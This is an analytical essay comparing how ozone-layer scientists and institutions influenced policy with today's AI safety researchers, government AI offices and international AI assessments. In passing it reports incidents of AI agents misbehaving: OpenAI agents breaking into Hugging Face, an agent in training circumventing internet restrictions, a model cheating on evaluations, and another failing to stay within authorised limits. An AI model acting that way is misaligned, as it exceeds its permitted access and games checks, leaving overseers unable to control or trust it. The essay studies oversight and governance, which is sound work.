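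AI developers have influence over researchers they do not employ because they control access to models. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Some employees have little more access than academics, but the belief still affects career choices. An outside evaluator who embarrasses a developer also cannot be sure of getting early access to its next model. OpenAI did allow METR to publish damaging results on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But OpenAI had set the terms of that test, and it shut down the main model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion before Wijk and colleagues could run new tests on it.

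Equity and confidentiality terms affect what people can say after they leave a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though he thought it would cost him most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back any such shares, then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. The case shows that a developer had the means to buy silence from the people best placed to judge it, and that publicity could make it give those means up.

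Ordinary share ownership can have a similar effect without any special clause. A safety researcher who owns part of an employer worth hundreds of billions of dollars loses money if governments restrict its products. Some people leave anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his shares had vested. His sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he is right. Colleagues who stayed were not necessarily swayed by money, because many thought they could do more good inside the company.

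### What insiders can do

Safety researchers who work for AI developers have a reasonable case for doing so. They can see how a new model behaves months before the public can, and can test versions that the company never releases. They may also be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. An outside critic who discovers a dangerous ability after release can only ask the company to withdraw the model, which may not help if people have already copied it. McFarland offers some support for this view, since he knew the science and worked for the company that had to change.

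Rowland never had an employer in the CFC industry that might agree with him, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. This sequence is consistent with employees having persuaded their leaders, but OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave the executives another reason to sound cautious. A company also gives up very little by endorsing such calls until somebody asks it to slow down by a particular amount.

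OpenAI's pauses were more costly. In August 2026 it announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run. In September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

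The shelved release is the best evidence for the insiders' case, because OpenAI gave up or postponed income from a new product after an internal test found a problem. The training pauses are harder to interpret. They followed incidents that could have brought lawsuits, investigations and more break-ins, so a company with no safety researchers might also have paused. Even so, someone had to find the problems, explain them and decide which training was too risky to continue, and outsiders could hardly have done that in time.

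Amodei also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see what employees see while being paid by someone else. METR's study of Anthropic's research is the fullest example so far of such access, but it started a month before the promise, so it can't be counted as a result of it. Anthropic also kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public version, and an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is limited in the same way as an employee. The arrangement would be stronger if evaluators could report everything to a public body, even if trade secrets had to be kept from the public.

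### Persuading the company or capturing the expert

If a company and its experts agree, an outsider can't tell from the agreement which of them changed. DuPont's case is relatively easy to judge because outside scientists had argued for controls since 1974 and the company accepted them in 1988. We could compare what AI safety researchers thought before they joined a developer with what they think now. A change of mind would not prove capture, since insiders may have learned something. We would need to know whether independent researchers who saw the same evidence changed their minds too, but they rarely get to see it.

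A company's promises are a better test of its commitment when they are hard to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise would have mattered most in that situation, because developers are most likely to face pressure to cut corners when competitors are close behind.

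Anthropic's defenders can argue that a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones. Someone could sincerely believe this, and it might be true. It is also what a developer would want its safety staff to believe, because it justifies continuing to compete as a safety measure. CFC producers could have made a similar argument, since a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to its rivals without saving much ozone. But nobody claimed that a responsible producer's CFCs would protect the ozone layer from other producers' CFCs.

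The argument would look less like an excuse if Anthropic's safety researchers also said what would make them oppose continuing, and if they supported binding rules for every developer, including Anthropic. Amodei's later call for developers to coordinate their pace is some evidence that the company saw competition as a problem to solve. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic accepted a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

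OpenAI's pauses make it harder to judge companies by their pledges alone. Anthropic's written promise to pause work proved less durable than it looked, and months after Anthropic gave it up, OpenAI, though under pressure, stopped some of its own work when it thought it had to. To find out how much the safety staff influenced such decisions, we would need to know what they recommended before each one, including when the company went ahead against their advice. An embedded evaluator could keep that record, which would be useful even if the public saw it a year late.

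## Experts in government posts

Several of the experts who persuaded governments to protect the ozone layer also worked for those governments. They had public budgets, legal duties or seats at the negotiations, and no chemical company could take those away. An outside evaluator at an AI developer, by contrast, can stay only as long as the company allows it.

Robert Watson, a British chemist, measured reaction rates at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before moving to the agency's headquarters around 1980 to run its upper-atmosphere research. Congress had directed NASA in 1975 to study and monitor the upper atmosphere, and it later required regular reports, which gave Watson a recurring reason to review the science in public. He could fund laboratory chemistry, satellite instruments and the 1987 flights from Punta Arenas without first having to argue that NASA should study ozone, but he had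 no authority to regulate CFCs.

The Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1977, covered any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" in a way likely to endanger health or welfare. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) stresses how low this threshold was, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not have to prove that a gas caused harm. If the head of the EPA judged that a gas met the threshold, the law required the agency to propose rules for it. Anne Gorsuch, Ronald Reagan's first EPA head, showed little interest in doing so, but the duty remained after she left, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued to enforce it.

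In 1985, Secretary of State George Shultz and John Negroponte made Richard Benedick, a career diplomat rather than a scientist, chief US negotiator on ozone. He was then the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for environment, health and natural resources. He decided how the American delegation used the science, and he told it never to exaggerate, because even one inflated claim would have been easy for opponents to attack. His position was less secure than NASA's research programme, and opponents within the Reagan administration tried to have him removed.

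Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian plant scientist, ran UNEP from the mid-1970s until 1992. He could not compel governments to act, but he could call meetings, choose whom to invite and put draft texts in front of delegates. In April 1987, while negotiators were arguing over which chemicals to control, UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to run their models on the same assumptions. The results were similar enough to weaken the argument that the models were too inconsistent to guide policy. Tolba also kept his job as American and British governments changed.

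Industry had people in official positions too. According to Benedick, company executives often served on European delegations, and the Americans once found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Benedick was negotiating against the Europeans, and his testimony repeats at least one false story, that satellite computers rejected the low Antarctic readings. If he is right about the letterhead, the instruction is a clear case of industry capture.

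He also says that the British government stopped paying for its Antarctic ozone mission in 1985, and that American chemical manufacturers paid for it instead. He calls the government's motives obviously political but gives no evidence for this. A government post can protect a scientist from companies, but only while the government wants the work done.

### One text for all sides

Watson's most useful power may have been his ability to organise a review. In 1984 NASA and NOAA began an international assessment with five partners: the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. The resulting report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came out in 1986 in three volumes, with nearly 1,100 pages of text and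 86 pages of references.

The assessment replaced the competing national reviews with a single account for governments, which included its authors' doubts. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), scientists in 1985 could not yet distinguish any ozone loss due to CFCs from natural variation. But they considered substantial losses likely in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, after which the ozone layer would need decades or centuries to recover.

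The assessment's sponsors also mattered. The European Community was the main opponent of strict controls, but its Commission had helped sponsor the assessment, so European negotiators could hardly dismiss the science as American. This removed some of the excuses for delay, but European governments could accept the whole assessment and still want to protect their chemical companies. Their negotiators still opposed strict controls when formal talks began in December 1986.

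The Montreal Protocol made such reviews permanent. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of qualified experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened. The parties endorsed Tolba's four panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The technical and economic panels merged after 1990.

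Governments choose the panels' members and the questions the panels answer, but they don't edit the science. The scientific panel's four co-chairs plan the report with advice from other researchers, and reviewers comment on the drafts by post. The scientists then meet for a week to agree on each chapter's conclusions and finish the summary. The 1998 report involved 304 researchers from 35 countries. The technology panel instead has standing committees of experts from industry, government and universities, and it became a regular adviser on whatever the parties needed to know.

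Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how the panels could affect the treaty. The original protocol did not cover it. Between 1990 and 1992 the scientists identified it as a significant cause of ozone loss, and in 1992 governments agreed to freeze its use in developed countries. Over the next few years the technology panel found alternatives for most uses, and governments then agreed on phase-out dates. UNEP presents findings and decisions side by side in this way for the whole decade, which can suggest more influence than it proves, and the editors, including Watson and the EPA's Stephen Andersen, had helped to run the panels. But the panels also reported findings that did not favor tighter controls. In 1998 the scientists reported that their 1994 projections had overstated ozone loss, and they lowered methyl bromide's estimated ozone depletion potential from 0.6 to 0.4.

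### The government offices for AI

AI experts also hold government posts, and some of their offices have more staff than the handful of officials who worked on ozone at the State Department or the EPA. The powers of these offices vary widely.

| Office | Size | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None | By agreement with developers |
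| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed | $10 million a year | None | By agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, impose fines and have a model withdrawn | Can require it by law |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Four leaders from existing agencies | None of its own | Through other agencies, if at all |

The British government created its AI safety institute in 2023, first as a task force under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Former employees of AI developers know what to test and whom to ask for access, but they may share their old colleagues' assumptions. A government that wants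 to avoid this will struggle to find other people with as much experience of the best models.

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it leniently, but a move to industry can also bring scientific knowledge into a company, as McFarland's may have done at DuPont.

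The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had trouble keeping a leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

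The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October story from The Information about a more formal plan, under which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both stories rely on unnamed officials, and it isn't clear how much of the plan the administration has carried out.

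Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because advice that never reaches the president's staff is unlikely to have much effect. Benedick and Watson also worked for an administration whose senior members disagreed with them, but NASA had to publish its assessments, so officials could not suppress those they disliked. If outsiders cannot read the American centre's findings, it can contribute little to public debate even if it is close to power.

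The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, was already a Commission official, and she recruited technical specialists to work alongside lawyers and administrators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through the developer's systems, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has had these powers for only four months, and nobody can yet tell how it will use them against a large American company.

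In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the newest and highest-ranking body, the "Super Intelligence Force". It answers to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal personnel office. The force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

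None of the four is an AI safety researcher. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry, though Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he helped establish a cybersecurity practice at his law firm. He later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor. His lack of technical training need not disqualify him, since Benedick was not a chemist. But Benedick could draw on a large public assessment by named scientists, whereas Clayton's nearest source of expertise is a centre with $10 million, no permanent head and no current publications.

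Clayton's aims also differ from those of the ozone officials. Trump told the force to keep America leading the world in AI, and Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high". Someone can believe this and still take safety seriously, but an expert who thinks development should slow would have to argue against the force's first purpose.

### Who writes the assessments

AI has two international assessments, and neither has the ozone panels' formal link to a treaty.

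| Assessment | Who commissioned it | Who writes it | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | NASA, NOAA and five partners | About 150 scientists | The scientists |
| Scientific panel of the Montreal Protocol | The treaty's parties | Researchers whom the co-chairs organise | The scientists, at a week-long meeting |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Governments, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | More than 100 experts | The chair and the writers |
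| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | 40 members, with no government instructions | The members |

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Pouget and colleagues note that Britain set the original rules alone and gave the chair full editorial control. A panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the 2024 interim report and record dissent, but could not veto its contents. Ireland's representative recorded a complaint that the tone was "excessively negative".

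This arrangement lets the writers describe disagreement without bargaining over every sentence. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that current systems were not capable enough to cause it, but wide disagreement about whether it would happen in the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is an honest summary of the field, but it does not tell a minister how many experts hold each view or which evidence would change their minds.

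Bommasani (2025) says in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report synthesises evidence but does not form a consensus. He compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument rather than voting. If they can't agree, they use fixed terms for degrees of confidence, describe other interpretations and attach dissenting comments. The ozone scientists' week-long meeting served a similar purpose on a smaller scale, because people who disagreed about a chapter had to find wording they could all defend.

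Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise something similar. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it could include far more of the field than a panel of government nominees. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on AI industry money, but thinks rules on conflicts of interest can deal with this. They might, but they work best when only some of the experts have a conflict. A better process also can't guarantee agreement among researchers whose estimates of the danger differ as much as the surveys found.

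The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February, before a summit in New Delhi. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, but *Time* magazine reported that the United States, which had supported the previous edition, declined to. The report therefore lacks the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers, although American scientists still contribute to it. By contrast, American agencies led the ozone assessment.

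The UN panel has the same difficulty. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarize AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, informing policy without prescribing it. The panel does not cover military uses. Bommasani thought President Trump's speech to the UN that September might jeopardize its role. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they can disagree with one another without first getting approval from a foreign ministry.

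Pouget and colleagues recommended involving governments more closely, through a broad UN report modeled on the IPCC's, alongside a separate annual report by independent scientists on the most advanced AI systems. In the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can dilute the findings, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to reject later. The UN instead chose an expert panel without line-by-line approval, which should be faster but gives governments less reason to regard the conclusions as their own.

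In the summer of 1987, Benedick recommended a formal international assessment of climate change. Some officials hostile to environmental rules supported him because they expected governments to gain control over the science, which environmental groups feared. He believed that most scientists would resist political pressure and that governments would listen more closely to a body they had helped to create. He thinks the IPCC's later record has largely proved him right.

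### What the posts allow experts to do

Governments do employ experts who understand the danger of AI. The stronger criticism of their placement is that their posts give them little power to make anyone act on what they find.

No British or American AI office has a duty like the one in the Clean Air Act, which limited an EPA head's freedom to do nothing after judging a gas dangerous. If the UK institute concludes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, it can warn ministers and the developer, but no law requires either to respond. The European AI Act comes closer. It provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission may then use its powers, but does not have to.

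The offices also differ in how well they survive political change. Britain's institute kept working when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and in 2025 it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The American centre has changed its name, leadership and publishing practices under one president. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would need other provisions to require developers to cooperate. The EU AI Office is the most secure, because European governments and the European Parliament would have to change the law to remove its main powers.

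Politics also affected ozone experts. Watson later worked at the White House and the World Bank. He chaired the IPCC from 1997 but lost that position in 2002, when the George W. Bush administration backed another candidate. The Montreal Protocol's panels could continue their work after losing a chair because the treaty still required the next report.

The largest difference is that officials in Britain and the United States who want to test an AI model before release need the developer to provide it, whereas Watson did not need DuPont's permission to fly through the ozone hole. Developers have some reason to cooperate, since a company that turned away government testers might face bad publicity or new laws. But they can still decide when testing starts and how much the testers see.

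La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a longer version of the Associated Press story, notes that private evaluators also depend on the companies' consent. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that developers also promised, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that a committee to oversee them is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asks what government testers are supposed to do if companies hire their own evaluators. The testers could check the auditors' work, but only if the companies cannot withdraw the testers' access.

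American officials have legal powers over people who misuse AI. In October 2026 the attorney general set up a task force to coordinate such cases and support Clayton's group, according to Executive Gov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors can compel a company to hand over evidence, but they usually begin after someone has broken the law. The Clean Air Act let the EPA act on a reasonable expectation of harm. Clayton's group could ask Congress for a comparable power over AI when it reports early in 2027, but Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group was chartered to find ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers.

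## Divisions inside each community

AI researchers give conflicting advice, as ozone scientists did for more than a decade, so an official with legal powers over a technology still has to decide which experts to believe. Later accounts often leave out the ozone disputes, partly because many of the scientists who disagreed went on to write reports together.

### Whether scientists should ask for a ban

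Rowland thought that a chemist who found a danger should also tell people what to do about it. James Lovelock disagreed. He disliked the "missionary" zeal of Rowland and Molina and wanted "a bit of British caution" (Brooks 2012, *Sherwood Rowland*). Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, took Rowland's side and asked the Los Angeles Times who would explain the political meaning of scientific work if scientists didn't. Rowland could also be hard on colleagues. At one meeting he dismissed the idea that weather had caused the ozone hole as "the tooth fairy theory".

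An episode in 1976 shows how a campaigning scientist could confuse the public. Scientists had realised that nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere might bind some of the chlorine and make it harmless. Rowland announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 per cent too high, before he had checked the result thoroughly or let others review it. The National Academy of Sciences postponed a report on CFCs, and a British newspaper suggested that the aerosol scare might be over. Two months later Rowland found a mistake in his calculations. When the Academy's report appeared, the *New York Times* said it recommended a curb on aerosols, while a *Washington Post* headline said it opposed a ban.

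Brooks blames the episode for part of the long delay before governments acted. That seems too strong for the United States. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reports that the Academy saw no imminent danger and thought the country could safely wait two years. Yet within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays. The confusion may have mattered more in Europe, where governments were already reluctant to act.

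In *Interview of Tony Cox*, the British chemist described to Brysse (2009) a practical way round the dispute. Scientists who wrote assessments told politicians what would follow from each course of action and left the choice to them. Scientists who disliked Rowland's campaigning could therefore write a report with him without endorsing a ban.

### British caution and American urgency

In November 1979 a British environment minister told Parliament that the latest British and American reports used similar evidence and reached reasonably similar estimates of ozone loss, but differed in how much confidence to place in those estimates (Hansard, 1979). The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) gives the figures, which assume that CFC emissions stay roughly constant.

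| Who made the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| NASA | 15–18% |
| Oxford | 16% |
| Harwell, a British government laboratory | 13% |
| British Meteorological Office | 11% |

The Americans relied on one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. British scientists objected that such models leave out winds, seasons and sudden changes in temperature. Harwell's own estimate ranged from 6 to 22 per cent, depending on how fast air moved up and down in the model. So the two countries disagreed about whether a simplified model was good enough to act on.

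The British also calculated the effect of waiting. If the world stopped emitting CFCs completely in 1983 instead of 1979, the maximum ozone loss would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The European Commission concluded that a five-year delay was acceptable. But the British had assumed that emissions would stop completely after the delay, and European governments had no plans for that. The Commission also admitted that scientists would not solve the models' problems within five years, so waiting was unlikely to settle the argument.

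Cox remembered British scientists as convinced that the problem was serious, so the caution of official reports may not have been typical of them. Britain also had a large CFC producer, ICI. Cox thought ICI's scientists were good and took the issue seriously, but its managers expanded production of another chemical that could damage ozone, to some extent against scientific advice.

### Why the ozone disputes did not harden

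A few scientists rejected the case against CFCs altogether. In the 1970s industry groups hired Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics, to promote their side, according to *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012). Fred Singer, an American physicist, argued in the late 1980s and 1990s that the evidence was too weak to justify a phase-out. He later became a well-known climate sceptic, and NRDC's *Remembering Sherry Rowland* notes that others who had attacked Rowland did the same. Brooks writes that as late as 1992 a Brazilian meteorologist told a forum organised by MIT scientists that any extra chlorine came from sea spray and volcanoes.

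Measurements made this claim hard to defend. Sea salt dissolves in rain, which removes nearly all of it before it can reach the stratosphere. In the 1990s, satellites found fluorine compounds there in about the amounts that CFCs would produce, and neither sea spray nor volcanoes could supply so much. The sceptics could still attract an audience, but they had no separate measurements to support a rival science.

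Scientists on both sides of the Atlantic also worked from much of the same data. From the late 1970s two panels, one international and one run by NASA, recommended reaction rates for modellers to use. Robert Watson and another American-based chemist served on both. The panels sometimes chose different values when the experiments were unclear, but modellers could then trace a difference in their forecasts to a particular reaction and measure it again.

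UNEP's *Contribution by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* lists seven British scientists as major contributors to the joint assessment of 1985, four of them as chapter authors. Cox, who led the chemistry chapter, told Brysse that the authors tried to agree on the best answer instead of listing both sides, because a non-expert left to choose was more likely to get it wrong. Joseph Farman, who had reported the ozone hole, later joined the British government's review group. Ministers remained cautious for longer. In October 1987 one told the House of Lords that the evidence pointed strongly to CFCs but that the global implications were "still unclear" (Hansard, 1987).

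The ozone policy question was also narrow. People argued about how far and how soon to cut one family of chemicals, so supporters of a ban and supporters of a freeze could settle on a figure in between and change it later. Disputes about AI are harder to settle this way.

### AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, replied with three colleagues that the letter focused on imaginary future systems. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power, and that regulators should deal with that. This view has a practical advantage, since a court can examine a biased hiring system today but not a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

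Yoshua Bengio has replied that governments can work on both. He argues that severe future harms need early attention because they may be irreversible. Some evidence suggests that the two concerns don't compete for public attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, reported in 2025 on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about extinction risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether the two concerns compete for research money or ministers' time.

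The two fields have more in common on paper than in public arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, most of them from a list of research organisations and individual authors. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. They also used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity between two texts, a and b, is:

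similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Average similarity between the two fields rose over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent rise by making everyone's prose more alike.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worried about unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, secrecy about training data, and weak governance, but they often wanted different things from the same work. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations so that people could challenge a system's decisions and hold someone accountable, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Ethics research commonly involved the people a system affects, which safety papers almost never did.

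This overlap may exaggerate how close the communities are. The largest group of safety papers dealt with faulty design and testing, including problems familiar to any software engineer. Researchers who fear loss of control may have less in common with ethicists than those papers suggest. The study also left out blogs and social media, where much of the hostility appears.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would remove the boundary altogether. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety, whether the harm is discrimination or extinction. This definition would stop people from dismissing a problem because it belongs to the other field, but governments would still have to decide which problem to fund first.

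### What AI safety researchers want governments to do

People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether companies should keep building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals and that people might not survive a first mistake. Their critics doubt that governments could enforce a ban for decades and expect weaker systems to provide useful warnings first.

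Dario Amodei wants developers to slow down together, which would give safety work time to catch up without giving up AI's benefits. Supporters of a ban can reply that building an uncontrollable system more slowly still ends badly, and that a company head has an interest in a pace his company can tolerate. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that even a pause would backfire. She wrote that researchers learn to control AI by working on the best models, and that a pause in careful countries would help careless ones. The usual answer is that researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, because nobody can yet fully explain or reliably control existing models.

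AI safety researchers also disagree about where to work. Jan Leike resigned as a head of alignment research at OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the company had put products before safety, and then joined Anthropic. He evidently still thought he could do more from inside a company, where staff can change how a model is trained. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and started a non-profit that can publish forecasts without a developer's approval. Employers can influence the researchers who work for them, while researchers outside the companies often lack the evidence they need.

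AI researchers also disagree about whether to publish model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, favours publishing them because he fears that a few companies would otherwise control much of what people read and know. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, since users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders of open models answer that critics should count only the danger these models add to what people can already do with search engines and closed models.

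The last of these disputes is about how to handle rivalry between countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States must stay ahead of China, partly because a secure lead would let it slow down for safety at the critical moment. But China would probably respond by speeding up, which could use up the lead. In Beijing that year, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other scientists proposed international "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. An uncontrolled system would threaten both countries, whoever built it. But inspectors would need a way to tell what a foreign data centre was training.

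These positions don't fall along a single line. Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously but still wanted America to build quickly, and someone who wants to pause the largest models may be happy to see smaller ones published. A government therefore can't settle halfway between two camps, as the ozone negotiators could. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than others, since a government can lift a pause but can't retrieve published weights.

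### A close-knit field

Many people with these conflicting aims belong to the same social world. For *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied its online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community, many of whose members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to an abstract from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where the team worked, the community's ideas stay in the global debate because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

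Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Haas also requires shared causal beliefs and a common policy aim, so AI safety may well meet their definition but not his. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in as much depth as AI safety, so their work can't show that AI safety is the more inward-looking field.

Some AI safety researchers see little need to persuade outsiders. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons colleagues gave him for not publishing in academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Academic specialists in language models complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. But avoiding journals and conferences can be reasonable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed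 out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models have changed.

Speed can also leave mistakes undiscovered. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. The result also partly reflects timing, because new papers appear before anyone has had time to replicate them. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, which counts against the idea that researchers in the field hide their doubts.

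### Whether division costs experts their influence

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that experts on AI's present harms and experts on its future harms lose influence by fighting each other. Politicians have limited attention, and if the two groups compete for it in public, officials may treat them as interest groups and discount them both. Meanwhile, other people's views of AI, such as the idea that it is an arms race, may become fixed in policy. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume a united community has more influence.

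Stix and Maas's example of a damaging split is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of molecules. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule, and had warned that they might multiply out of control. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, thought chemistry made such machines impossible. Their public exchange in 2003 helped reduce an uncertain field to two simple, opposing positions. Stix and Maas see the dispute as a missed chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

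The dispute between Drexler and Smalley is weaker evidence than it seems that division harms a field. It did not stop nanotechnology from getting money. In December 2003, just after their exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Drexler's programme lost support, and his warnings lost some of their audience, but that might also have happened if most chemists had united behind Smalley.

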